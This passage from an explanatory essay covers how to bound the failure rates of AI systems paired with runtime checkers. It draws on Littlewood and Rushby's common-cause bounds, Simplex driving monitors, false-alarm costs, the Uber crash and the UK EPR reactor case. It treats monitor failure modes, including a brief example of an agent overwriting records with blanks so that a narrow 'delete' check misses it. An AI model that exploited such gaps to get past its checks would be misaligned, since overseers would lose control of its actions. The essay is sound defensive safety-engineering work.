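which can never exceed PA / C. With an AI channel at 10⁻³ and C at 10⁻⁵, no checker can improve the claim more than 100-fold. If developers make the AI ten times more reliable, the limit drops to tenfold.

This makes a precise estimate of PB, the hardest quantity in the calculation to estimate, somewhat less important. Once PA × PB is down to about the size of C, arguing for a smaller PB does little to reduce the estimated chance of failure on the next demand, and an assessor's effort is better spent on what the two channels share. A smaller PB still helps over a long lifetime, because it lowers the chance that the checker has a flaw at all.

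### What the value of C has to cover

Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put the chance of a true common-cause failure as low as 10⁻⁷. They use 10⁻⁵ because C also has to cover any other link between the assessor's beliefs about the AI and beliefs about the checker. They argue that such links can come only from shared causes, not from hard demands, because perfection covers every demand at once.

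Even so, a C of 10⁻⁵ may be too small to cover the links. For the earlier assessor, who saw a 10% chance that the whole task was much harder than it looked, the mean of the product was about 10⁻⁴. Multiplying the separate means and adding a C of 10⁻⁵ gives only 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, less than a quarter of that. This assessor would need a C of about 9 × 10⁻⁵.

Taken literally, C is the chance of a fault so severe that the pair fails every time, and a single success would rule that out. Real shared faults are more like the one in the A340, which did no harm until an unusual combination of failures exposed it. It is more realistic to multiply the chance that a shared fault exists by how often it would defeat both channels. A 1% chance of a fault that does so on one demand in 1,000 adds 10⁻⁵ to the pair's pfd, as does a fault that certainly exists and does so on one demand in 100,000. In the first case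 there is a 99% chance that no shared fault ever causes harm, while in the second a heavily used system is almost bound to fail.

### Claim limits

If an assessor could set C to zero, estimates of 10⁻⁴ for both PA and PB would give a bound of 10⁻⁸, which Littlewood and Rushby say approaches the range needed for trains and other mass transit. With C at 10⁻⁵, the bound is a thousand times higher.

Littlewood and Rushby report that British assessors commonly refuse to accept a failure probability below about 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for any system, even when the calculation gives a lower one. The recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems was 10⁻⁵. They interpret these claim limits as a judgement that some doubt about safety requirements and shared hazards will always remain. A limit also stops applicants from arguing for a value of C so low that it no longer covers the links between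 beliefs.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) make a more general argument in *Probing the Improbable*, which uses the supposed risk of disaster from the Large Hadron Collider as its main example. When an analysis gives a tiny probability of disaster, the chance that the analysis itself is flawed may matter far more than the result. They write the probability of a disaster X, given an argument A that may or may not be sound, as

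P(X) = P(X | A sound) × P(A sound) + P(X | A flawed) × P(A flawed).

Suppose a safety case puts the pair's pfd at 10⁻⁸, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its reasoning is wrong. Suppose also that, if it is wrong, the checker is useless and the pair fails as often as the AI alone, at 10⁻³. The possibility of faulty reasoning then contributes 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ to the pair's pfd, a hundred times the figure in the safety case.

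Littlewood and Rushby's formula has the same structure but sets the chance of failure to 1 when there is a shared fault. Ord and colleagues' version is less pessimistic, because a flawed safety argument does not make disaster certain. But the assessor has to supply two numbers that are hard to estimate. A claim limit avoids the need for both by fixing a floor in advance.

A fixed floor gives developers no credit for separating the two channels more thoroughly once their claim has reached the limit. A research report published by ONR describes a related problem in risk models of whole plants, where analysts lack guidance on making software estimates realistic enough that software failures do not artificially dominate the results.

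The same limit per demand also allows some systems to fail much more often than others. At 10⁻⁵, an AI service that makes a million risky decisions a day would fail about ten times a day, far more often than a reactor protection system that rarely has to act. But the AI service also gathers evidence much faster. About 460,000 demands without a failure would support a pfd below 10⁻⁵ for the pair with 99% confidence, shared faults included, and the service would face that many in about half a day. This works only if whoever judges the outcomes can recognise a failure that both the AI and the checker missed.

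### Reducing what the two share

Littlewood and Rushby are more optimistic about monitored architectures, where the checker only raises an alarm. There they replace C with M, the rate of missed hazards caused by machinery that the two share:

rate of missed hazards ≤ M + FA × PB,

where FA is the assessor's estimate of how often the AI violates a safety property for other reasons.

They argue that C is unnecessary here because the two channels have different jobs. Engineers build the main channel from long, detailed software requirements, whereas the checker tests a few properties taken directly from the safety case. Misreading the detailed requirements should therefore not affect the checker. That leaves shared sensors and connections, which designers can separate, simplify or analyse until M is small.

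Suppose the AI violates a property once every 1,000 hours and the checker has a 0.1% chance of being imperfect. If M is 10⁻⁵ per hour, the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Cutting M to 10⁻⁷ lowers the bound tenfold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, without any change to the AI or the checker.

Littlewood and Rushby regard the A340's fuel system as an unsuitable design rather than a counterexample. That seems fair, since the investigators' remedy was a modest change to the warning logic. But many engineers and regulators had accepted the original logic, so a claim that M is small needs evidence from an analysis of every connection between the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby give no figure for M.

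The argument for dropping C is also weaker for some AI systems. Developers may train an AI on a written policy and then derive the checker's rules from the same document. Both will then miss anything the policy leaves out and any hazard the safety case overlooks.

### When the checker needs the same view of the world

A checker for a car or a robot has to know what is around it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides this knowledge into a local model, which records where things are, and a domain model, which describes how they move. Engineers can write a domain model by hand, using the physics of braking for instance, and check each action the AI proposes against it. The local model is harder, because it usually comes from the AI's own learned perception.

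Several published safety layers for self-driving cars, including Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, check the car's actions against the same model of its surroundings that the AI uses. If perception misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian is absent from that model, and even a flawless checker will approve driving into them. In the formula, every such miss belongs in M. If perception errors caused 60% of a car's dangerous actions, a perfect checker of this kind could reduce those actions by a factor of only about 1.7.

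A checker can instead use simpler perception that engineers can verify. Automatic emergency braking is the obvious model, but it covers only some hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. Sudden braking can also be dangerous, or intolerable for passengers if it happens often.

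### Perception Simplex and Synergistic Simplex

Perception Simplex, a 2024 design by a group that includes Lui Sha, applies the Simplex idea to seeing obstacles. *Synergistic Simplex*, from an overlapping group, describes how it works and then extends it. A conventional algorithm groups the points returned by a lidar, or laser scanner, into objects. It doesn't identify them. The designers derived a condition under which the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x:

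y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. If k were 0.02 and b were 0.1 metres, the checker would be certain to detect a one-metre obstacle within 45 metres. The car would then have to drive slowly enough to stop in that distance. If the AI misses an obstacle that the checker has found, the checker stops the car.

The guarantee assumes that sensors work and that obstacles are stationary or moving away from the car. It therefore doesn't cover someone stepping into the road or a lidar failure. In the tested car, a lidar failure could affect both layers because both used lidar.

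A checker that cannot see lane markings will brake for harmless objects beside the road. Synergistic Simplex lets it use the AI's estimate of where the lanes are, which certification standards normally forbid. Its authors model the driving software as a graph in which faults can pass from one function to the next, and derive a rule for what the checker may borrow:

- It may use a function that neither feeds the AI's obstacle detector nor depends on it. Lane detection is their example.
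- It may not use a function that feeds the obstacle detector. A fault there could blind the AI and the checker together.
- They exclude functions that depend on the obstacle detector, because these would create feedback loops that their model does not cover.

The group tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and scenario. They made the AI miss an obstacle in every run:

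| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in a nearby lane |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | Crashed in every run | Finished 10 of 10 routes |
| Perception Simplex | No crashes, stopped every time | Finished 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, using lane estimates | No crashes, stopped every time | Finished 7 of 10 |

There were no crashes in the nearby-lane scenario, but ten runs are far too few to establish a low crash rate, so the safety claim depends on the proof. In a separate simulator, the checker sent the location of the missed obstacle back to the AI's planner, which then completed 29 of 39 routes without an emergency stop.

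The proof guarantees that the car stays safe if obstacle detection fails while lane detection works. The group argues that relying on lane detection gives up nothing, because a car with faulty lane detection is already unsafe. But borrowing the lane estimate creates a new way to fail. If a bad estimate places a stopped lorry in the next lane, the original checker would still brake, while the new one might only ease off the accelerator.

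The paper's formulas show the difference when obstacle and lane detection have both failed. Suppose a lane fault causes an unsafe action 10% of the time on its own and misleads the checker half the time, while an unchecked obstacle fault always causes an unsafe action. The chance of an unsafe action is then 10% with Perception Simplex, 55% with Synergistic Simplex and 100% with the AI alone. The paper calls the added risk marginal, which is true only if the two functions rarely fail together.

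The two functions may fail together more often than the rule implies. The rule treats two functions as independent if neither feeds the other, even if a third function or a sensor feeds both. In the experiment, one end-to-end neural network produced both the obstacle detections and the lane estimates from the same camera and lidar data. An assessor would need to measure how often both are wrong at once before accepting the design's gain in performance.

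### Diverse perception and narrower tasks

Bloomfield and Rushby would give the safety layer its own learned perception, preferably with its own sensors. The safety layer's task can be simpler than the AI's. The AI has to distinguish a cyclist from a pedestrian to predict where each will go, while the safety layer can draw a generous box around any object and keep the car out of it.

Combining several views also carries risks. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was wheeling a bicycle. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or other, and never determined her path. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a design that continually predicts what its sensors should report next. A large mismatch between the prediction and the sensor data would trigger slower reasoning. For example, if a car ahead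 suddenly disappeared, the system might infer that an undetected lorry was hiding it and slow down.

They do not claim that diverse perception makes failures independent. Some scenes are hard for every system, and learned models tend to share errors, so they give this layer only weak credit:

| Where the checker gets its view of the world | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| The AI's own perception | No, because the checker misses whatever the AI missed |
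| A second learned system | Weakly, because nobody can show that the two fail independently |
| Conventional sensors and software | Yes, for the hazards it can detect, but it may intervene too often or too abruptly |
| A second learned system, with a conventional back-up behind both | Yes, through the back-up, which should have to act less often |

The last arrangement resembles the one in a nuclear plant, where a limitation system is meant to correct problems before the shutdown system has to act. The learned safety layer makes emergency stops rarer, but the safety claim still depends on the conventional back-up.

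Bloomfield and Rushby suggest making that back-up less crude by dividing the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which developers allow it to operate, such as motorways in daylight. Each of the resulting "micro-ODDs" would have its own simple checker. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while non-AI cameras that look further ahead might control speed on a motorway. A separate detector would identify which conditions apply and select the checker.

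That detector becomes a new shared mechanism, and a wrong choice could leave the car with a checker that cannot detect the hazard. The A340's warning computer made this kind of selection when it discarded the back-up signal. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that engineers would have to assure the detector, but think its task is simple enough to make this feasible.

Developers can sometimes avoid the perception problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus, which would not need sophisticated AI perception if it ran on an isolated track. Similarly, conventional navigation equipment can keep an AI-controlled drone inside a fixed block of airspace without recognising anything in it.

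## What the checker watches, and the cost of false alarms

Because a checker cannot detect harm directly, it tests a property that its designers chose as a sign of safety, such as a distance staying above a limit or a command not containing certain words. A perfect checker responds correctly whenever that property is violated, but whether a violation means real danger depends on what Littlewood and Rushby call the fidelity of the property.

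### American Airlines Flight 903

On 12 May 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 flying from Boston to Miami stalled at about 16,000 feet near West Palm Beach, Florida. It rolled steeply left and right and fell more than 3,000 feet, and one passenger was seriously injured. While the pilots tried to recover, their main displays went blank for two or three seconds, leaving only the standby instruments. The first officer said this happened "when the situation was at its gravest".

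*Safety Recommendation* (1998), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board to the aviation regulator, explains why the displays on Flight 903 lost data. The computers behind them monitored how fast readings such as roll angle were changing. If a reading changed faster than a set limit, the computers reset and spent several seconds testing whether the data was unreliable. Flight 903 was rolling faster than the limit of 40 degrees a second, so the monitor removed accurate data.

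The monitor worked as specified. It did not cause the stall, which the NTSB attributed to the crew's failure to maintain airspeed. But it left the pilots without their main instruments when they most needed them. The NTSB asked for a software change to prevent resets during an upset, and the US regulator, the FAA, proposed a directive on the problem in 2002.

Another protection on the same aircraft was too slow for the upset. A limiter reduces how far the rudder can move as airspeed rises. Between 165 and 220 knots, it could keep up with airspeed changes of about 2.4 knots a second, which was enough for normal flight. During the upset, the airspeed rose by up to 10 knots a second. The rudder exceeded its limit for about 20 seconds, according to the NTSB's report on a later accident, American Airlines Flight 587.

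### Why fidelity is separate from perfection

Littlewood and Rushby reject treating a poorly chosen property as a flaw in the checker and including it in pB, because perfection has to be the same for every demand, while fidelity varies. An airliner hardly ever rolls at 40 degrees a second in ordinary flight, so such a reading probably means bad data, but in an upset it may well be true. The property could look excellent when averaged over all flying hours and still be wrong in most upsets. Fidelity is therefore a kind of reliability, and its value depends on the mix of situations.

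A small extension of their bound shows how much fidelity matters. Let m be the share of the AI's hazardous actions that do not violate the monitored property, and let FA now be the rate of all its hazardous actions. The checker can miss a hazard only if the property doesn't cover it or the checker is imperfect. Leaving aside shared machinery,

rate of missed hazards ≤ FA × (m + PB).

Suppose the AI causes a hazard once every 1,000 hours and the property fails to cover a fraction m = 10% of hazards. With PB at 10⁻², the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Reducing PB a hundredfold, to 10⁻⁴, lowers the bound by only 9%, while halving m instead lowers it by 45%.

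Like any detection rate, m depends on which hazards the AI causes, so testers have to measure it again whenever developers retrain the AI.

### Where the properties should come from

Littlewood and Rushby advise against drawing a monitor's properties from the requirements for the component it monitors, although these are the most obvious source. Critical software usually meets its written requirements, so a monitor that checks them will find little. The faults are often in the requirements themselves, and other dangers arise only when several components interact.

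They would take the properties to monitor from the safety case, which states conditions that must always hold, rather than from component requirements, which mostly list tasks to perform. In the A340 emergency, for example, a check on how fuel was distributed between the tanks could have raised an alarm much earlier than a check for low fuel. The safety case should already contain evidence that the main system meets these conditions. If that evidence is sound, the monitor is redundant, so its purpose is to protect against a mistake in the safety case.

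Some properties are easy to turn into a test. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a factory robot that must not collide with a person. A monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest obstacle, measured by a laser. When a system uses machine learning to interpret camera images, there is no similarly simple rule for the raw pixels. Ferreira and colleagues warn that trying to write one can produce a monitor that is too conservative or impossible to run.

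A low-fidelity property may also mean that the system needs a different design. Littlewood and Rushby doubt that anyone could have built a much better monitor for Flight 903's displays with the information available to it. They suggest changes such as adding checksums, extra data that reveals whether a message was corrupted in transit. A checksum tests for corruption directly, so it would not reject a reading merely because the aircraft was doing something unusual.

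### Harm with no checkable definition

"The assistant must not give harmful advice" is a reasonable safety objective, but nobody can write a short program that tests for it. Proof checkers avoid this problem because the rules of logic define exactly which steps are valid. There are no equally exact rules for judging much of what a general-purpose AI produces.

The checker can be another AI model that judges whether an output is harmful. It can cover many kinds of harm, but it makes mistakes, so it adds no confidence under the product bound. Any claim about the pair's reliability then has to come from testing the two together.

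The other option is to check something narrower, such as whether an agent is about to delete a company's customer database. This makes a small pB more plausible, but only for that one harm. If database deletions account for 5% of the harm an agent could do, a perfect check for them does nothing about the other 95%. A safety case would therefore need separate claims for different harms, and could use the checker to support only the claims about harms it covers.

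Even a narrow property can have low fidelity. A check that blocks every "delete" command still allows an agent to overwrite each customer's record with blanks. Denying the agent permission to change the database at all would prevent both, but it would also block useful edits. In general, a property that restricts what an agent can affect is likely to have higher fidelity than one that forbids suspicious commands.

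### A bound on false alarms

A broader property usually catches more hazards but also raises more false alarms. For a monitored architecture, Littlewood and Rushby give the bound

rate of false alarms ≤ M2 + F × PB2.

PB2 is the probability that the checker is imperfect with respect to false alarms, and F is the rate at which an imperfect checker would raise them. M2 is the rate of false alarms caused by machinery that the checker shares with the AI, such as a faulty sensor.

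A reliable AI does not prevent the checker's false alarms. A hazard goes unstopped only if the AI causes it and the checker misses it, but the checker can raise a false alarm by itself on any run. If it runs ten times a second, it has about 315 million chances a year to raise one. Keeping false alarms to one a year would require an error rate of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per run.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore ask for much stronger evidence about false alarms than about missed hazards, unless the consequences of a false alarm are modest. They suggest a PB2 of 10⁻⁶, compared with 10⁻³ for missed hazards. However, a PB2 of about 10⁻³ may be enough if tests show that F is around 10⁻³. These tests must produce no false alarms, since even one would prove the checker imperfect and raise PB2 to 1.

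Most checkers for AI raise some false alarms, so their bound is M2 + F. Developers can measure the total rate of false alarms directly, and ordinary use provides plenty of harmless cases to measure it on.

The bound assumes that the monitored property matches the real danger. On Flight 903, the pilots lost their displays for no good reason, but the formula would not count this as a false alarm because the monitor followed its specification. An assessor has to add such alarms separately.

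### Weighing false alarms against missed hazards

To compare the two kinds of failure, Littlewood and Rushby multiply each rate by its worst-case cost:

risk per hour ≤ c1 × (M1 + FA × PB1) + c2 × (M2 + F × PB2).

Here c1 is the cost of a missed hazard and c2 is the cost of a false alarm. For missed hazards, M1 is the shared-machinery rate and PB1 is the probability of imperfection.

Suppose an AI causes a hazard once every 1,000 hours, and each hazard costs £1 million if nobody stops it. Without a checker, the expected cost is £1,000 an hour. A checker with a PB1 of 10⁻² reduces this to at most £10 an hour, ignoring shared machinery. If the checker also raises one false alarm an hour, it is worth using as long as each false alarm costs less than £990. The formula leaves out the cost of correct alarms, although stopping the AI usually costs something.

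### Why most alarms may be false

When hazards are rare, even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an AI service makes a million decisions a day, and 10 of them are hazardous. Its checker catches all 10 but also raises an alarm on one in every 1,000 harmless decisions. That is about 1,000 false alarms a day, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real.

| False-alarm rate per harmless decision | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
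|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | 1% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 50% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 91% |

Making the AI safer lowers the share of alarms that are real. If developers cut its hazards from 10 a day to 1, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 is real at a false-alarm rate of 10⁻³.

If the checker blocks actions automatically, it stops about 1,000 legitimate ones a day. If people instead spend two minutes reviewing each alarm, the reviews take about 34 hours of work a day. The reviewers may also get used to dismissing alarms. If they dismiss half of the real ones, they prevent only five of the ten hazards, even if the checker catches them all.

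A slower second check could filter the alarms before anyone sees them. If it removed 99% of the false ones, about half of those remaining would be real. But any real alarm it removed would become a missed hazard, so the filter needs its own safety argument.

### Measuring what a checker adds and costs

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures, each averaged over the situations the system is meant to handle:

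- **Safety gain** is how much safer the AI is with the checker than without it.
- **Residual hazard** is how far the AI and checker together still fall short of the safety of a system with perfect perception.
- **Availability cost** is how much less of its task the system completes because of the checker.

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the hazard of the AI alone.

In one of their experiments, a simulated car drove along a city road until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A neural network looked for pedestrians and triggered the brakes. A separate monitor stopped the car if the camera image had too little contrast or if detected objects appeared implausibly suddenly. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke and sun flare, and scored the monitor in two ways:

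| What counts as success | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the network's errors in each image | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Preventing accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

By the first score, the monitor caught about three-quarters of the errors, and its false alarms did little harm. By the second, it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. False alarms did so much more harm by the second score because a single one ended the whole run. A monitor with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm on each image would stop 89% of 220-image runs.

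The exact figures matter less than the gap between the two scores. Only about eight runs had an accident without the monitor, and Guerin and colleagues had not tried to build the best possible monitor. The simulated car also stopped instantly and never set off again, which makes braking look more effective than it is and false alarms more disruptive. Still, a developer who reported only the first row would give a very misleading picture of the car's safety and usefulness.

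In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) applied the same measures to a network that finds runways in images taken during landing. They used three monitors in series. Two determined whether each image should reach the network, and the third checked for signs of error after the network had processed it.

One of the three monitors used simple rules to check that the aircraft's position and angle were within the range the network was designed for. Engineers can verify such rules, but this monitor cannot detect blur or fog in an image because neither changes the aircraft's position. The other two examined the image and the network's internal activity, so they could respond to blur or fog. But they relied on statistical patterns from the training data, which makes it much harder to support a claim that they are perfect.

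### The braking system that Uber switched off

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. According to the NTSB's report, this system was switched off whenever Uber's automated driver was in control. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and because the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

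Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the real crash, the car hit her at 39 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed at which the system was designed to brake for pedestrians. The system could therefore plausibly have saved her, but this is not certain.

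Uber also built a delay into its own software to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. When the software detected an emergency that needed hard braking, it waited one second while it verified the hazard or the human operator took over. Unnecessary braking can be dangerous, and other vehicles had already hit Uber's test cars from behind in 25 crashes, though these may have had other causes.

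The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, then waited one second. It could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of a crash, so it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, until about a second before the impact.

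The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing its capabilities had removed a layer of safety. When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it kept both systems on. Engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars and set rules for which system's braking command took priority. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, although it had lowered its maximum test speed from 45 mph to 25 mph.

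### When there is no safe fallback

An alarm prevents harm only if a safe response is available. A reactor can shut down, but an aircraft in flight needs another system to take over. That system can also fail, so every false alarm that switches to it adds a risk of failure.

Suppose a checker catches all of an AI's H hazards but also raises N false alarms. The fallback takes over H + N times and causes harm with probability r each time. The expected number of harmful events is r × (H + N), compared with H if there were no checker. The checker therefore reduces harm only if

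r < H / (H + N).

The right-hand side is the share of alarms that are real. In the earlier example, with 10 hazards and 1,000 false alarms a day, the fallback must fail less than 1% of the time. If it failed 5% of the time, there would be about 50 harmful events a day instead of 10. This assumes the fallback is as likely to fail after a false alarm as after a real one. It may fail less often after a false alarm, because the situation is often easier.

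Guerin and colleagues give the example of a drone that has lost track of its position and must land in a city. A neural network proposes landing zones away from roads and buildings, and a monitor re-examines them at higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when judged on the zones it rejected, but only about a third when judged on where the drone actually landed, because rejecting a good zone could leave no safe alternative. In some cases, the monitor made the landing more dangerous.

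Many software agents have a better fallback, which is to do nothing and ask a person. Holding back a payment for an hour is usually harmless, but stopping an agent halfway through moving records between two systems may cause harm unless developers have made each step reversible. A person can also be the fallback, but only with enough warning to understand the problem and act.

If no safe fallback exists, a checker can still warn people and record what went wrong, which may help them limit the damage or improve the AI. But it cannot prevent the failure, so developers cannot claim a lower failure rate for the pair than for the AI channel alone.

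## Failure-rate claims for whole systems, from reactors to AI

To claim a failure rate for a whole system, an assessor has to combine test results for the AI, a belief about the checker and an allowance for whatever the two share. An invented hospital system shows how this works when all the numbers are available, which is rare for real systems.

### An invented infusion system

An AI proposes how fast a pump should deliver a sedative. A checker blocks any rate above a maximum based on the patient's weight. When it blocks a rate, the pump keeps its current rate and alerts a nurse. The system fails if the pump starts delivering more than the correct maximum for that patient.

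Testers give the AI 4,600 cases that match the hospital's real mix of patients. Pharmacists judge its proposals without using the checker and find none that is too high. An assessor who began by treating every probability of failure on demand (pfd) as equally likely can then be 99% confident that pA, the AI's pfd, is below 10⁻³. The assessor's mean estimate of pA is 1/4,602, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴.

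The checker only has to look up a maximum and compare two numbers. The assessor studies a proof of the checker's code and a review of the dose table. The assessor is then 95% confident that pB, the probability that the checker is imperfect, is below 10⁻², but sets no limit on how high pB might be in the other 5%.

Both the AI and the checker read the patient's weight from the same record. If someone enters pounds as kilograms, the AI may propose an overdose and the checker will allow it. The assessor assigns a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ per proposal to this and any other shared cause, and treats this as a firm upper limit.

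The confidence statement follows from Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule of multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. The claims give 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵, and the doubts add up to 6%. With the allowance for shared causes,

pair's pfd < 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁵ = 2 × 10⁻⁵, with at least 94% confidence.

The mean needs a separate calculation. If the assessor uses only the two confidence statements, the bound that Zhao and colleagues proved allows a mean of about 0.01, because the AI might always fail in the 1% of cases where the claim about it is false. This value is far worse than the mean for the AI alone, and it is unreasonable here because an AI that always fails could not have passed 4,600 tests.

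The assessor can do better by using the whole distribution for pA. In the worst case, the 5% doubt about the checker coincides with the 5% of the distribution where the AI is least reliable. There, pA averages 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ in the rest. If the checker is certain to be imperfect in that 5%, the mean of pA × pB is at most

0.05 × 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ × 1 + 0.95 × 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵.

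Shared causes raise this to 5.5 × 10⁻⁵. If the hospital's AI makes 1,000 proposals a day, the expected number of overdoses is at most about 20 a year, compared with about 80 without the checker.

Further evidence can improve the two results by very different amounts:

| Change to the evidence | Confidence statement for the pair's pfd | Mean pfd, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | Below 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, at 94% | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
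| 46,000 clean proposals instead of 4,600 | Below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, at 94% | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 95% confidence that pB is below 10⁻³ | Below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, at 94% | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% confidence that pB is below 10⁻² | Below 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, at 98% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Certainty that pB is at most 10⁻¹ | Below 2.0 × 10⁻⁵, at 94% | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A separate scale for the checker, cutting shared causes to 10⁻⁶ | Below 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, at 94% | 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ |

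A stronger claim about the checker nearly halves the figure in the confidence statement but hardly changes the mean, which depends mostly on the remaining 5% doubt. A firm upper limit on pB substantially lowers the mean but hardly changes the confidence figure. A regulator should therefore decide which result matters before the developer spends money on evidence. More testing of the AI improves both results, but after 46,000 clean proposals, shared causes account for most of the remaining risk.

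The mean also depends on the uniform prior for pA, which another assessor might reject. Neither result covers a rate that is below the maximum but still dangerous for a particular patient, such as one whose liver clears the drug slowly. The hospital would need a separate argument for such cases.

### The UK EPR reactor

The nuclear industry has made some of the strongest numerical claims for pairs of systems. In 2009 the French companies EDF and AREVA were seeking British approval for the UK EPR, a reactor design whose protection relied on two computer platforms. The companies claimed a pfd of 10⁻⁵ for the common processing parts of one platform and 10⁻⁴ for those of the other, giving 10⁻⁹ for the combination.

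The Health and Safety Executive's *Step 3 Control and Instrumentation Assessment* explains the regulator's objection. Nuclear standards and guidance normally limit claims for a computer-based system to 10⁻⁴, so the first claim was beyond the limit and the second was at it. The assessor thought the figures would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate".

The case for combining them was also weak. The same company had originally developed both platforms, and the systems built on them were highly interconnected. Some less critical systems could send signals that affected more critical ones. As far as the regulator knew, the second platform had not been developed to the nuclear industry's standards for protection systems. For comparison, the combined claim at Sizewell B was 10⁻⁷ for the most frequent faults, and one of its two systems was not computerised.

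EDF and AREVA could not easily weaken their claims, because their own analysis showed that more credible figures would probably raise the plant's estimated risk close to or above the regulator's basic safety levels. The regulator suggested a hardware backup like the one already in Olkiluoto 3, a reactor of the same type in Finland.

The companies agreed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013) gives the revised figures:

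| System | Original pfd claim | Revised pfd claim |
|---|---|---|
| Main protection platform (Teleperm XS) | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Second computer platform (SPPA-T2000) | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Non-computerised backup | None | 10⁻³ |
| Product | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |

EDF Energy's safety report for the reactor lists the new reliability data and the added backup among the changes to its risk model. The claims for the individual systems became much more modest, but their product stayed the same. In 2017 Zhao and colleagues still cited 10⁻⁹ as the claim for the combined systems.

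The theory supports only part of that figure. The two computer platforms are both complex, so without evidence about how often they fail together, an assessor can say only that the chance of both failing is no higher than the better one's pfd of 10⁻⁴. The non-computerised backup may be simple enough to be perfect. If its 10⁻³ were a probability of imperfection instead of a pfd, the product bound for all three would be 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. That would be a different claim from the one the companies made, and it would need evidence that the backup has no design faults. Hardware breakdowns and causes common to all three would add to this. With Littlewood and Rushby's suggested allowance of 10⁻⁵ for common causes, the total would be about 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the product in the table.

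### What evidence the regulator wanted

Office for Nuclear Regulation guidance describes computer-based safety technology as "inherently complex and not amenable to traditional methods of reliability assessment". Inspectors therefore look for several kinds of evidence. One is "production excellence", which concerns how well the developers built the system. Another is independent confidence building, in which people test and analyse the finished software.

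The Office for Nuclear Regulation expected 50,000 statistical tests to support the claim of 10⁻⁴ for the main protection system. EDF and AREVA committed to at least 5,000 on representative hardware and planned to investigate running 50,000 on a simulator as research. The assessor still expected all 50,000 to run on representative hardware.

If the system passed every test, 50,000 tests would support a pfd below 10⁻⁴ with over 99% confidence. With 5,000 tests, confidence in that claim would be only 39%, although they would support a pfd below 10⁻³ with over 99% confidence. Simulated tests could make up the difference only if the simulator behaved like the real equipment in every way that affects safety.

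The companies also had to show that the systems were different enough, and they wrote graded criteria for this. At one level of "human diversity", different designers had to work on the two systems. A higher level required separate engineering management teams with no direct communication, though both could belong to the same company. Such rules probably reduce shared mistakes, but nobody can turn a diversity grade into a probability of joint failure. Knight and Leveson's programs were also written by different people, yet they often failed together.

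A search for shared parts produced more concrete results. It turned up common hardware and software components in the two supposedly diverse computer platforms. EDF and AREVA committed to replacing firmware in one and a communications chip in the other. They also proposed diverse versions of the modules that process sensor signals and control actuators, because more than one line of protection relied on them. Related work on the plant led to significant changes to its ventilation and power supplies. A failure-rate calculation that assumed three independent systems would not have revealed the need for any of these changes.

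In March 2013 the regulator accepted that the companies' submissions supported a reliability claim for the systems in combination. It was approving the approach at the design stage, and much of the demonstration was left for later. For example, the modules that would make up the non-computerised backup still had no definitive reliability data, so its 10⁻³ figure was more a target than a finding. No one had measured how often the systems would fail together, either.

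The regulator's intervention improved the design. The reactor gained a backup that used different technology, and communication between the main protection system and less critical systems became mostly one-way. The intervention did much less to establish that the final number was true.

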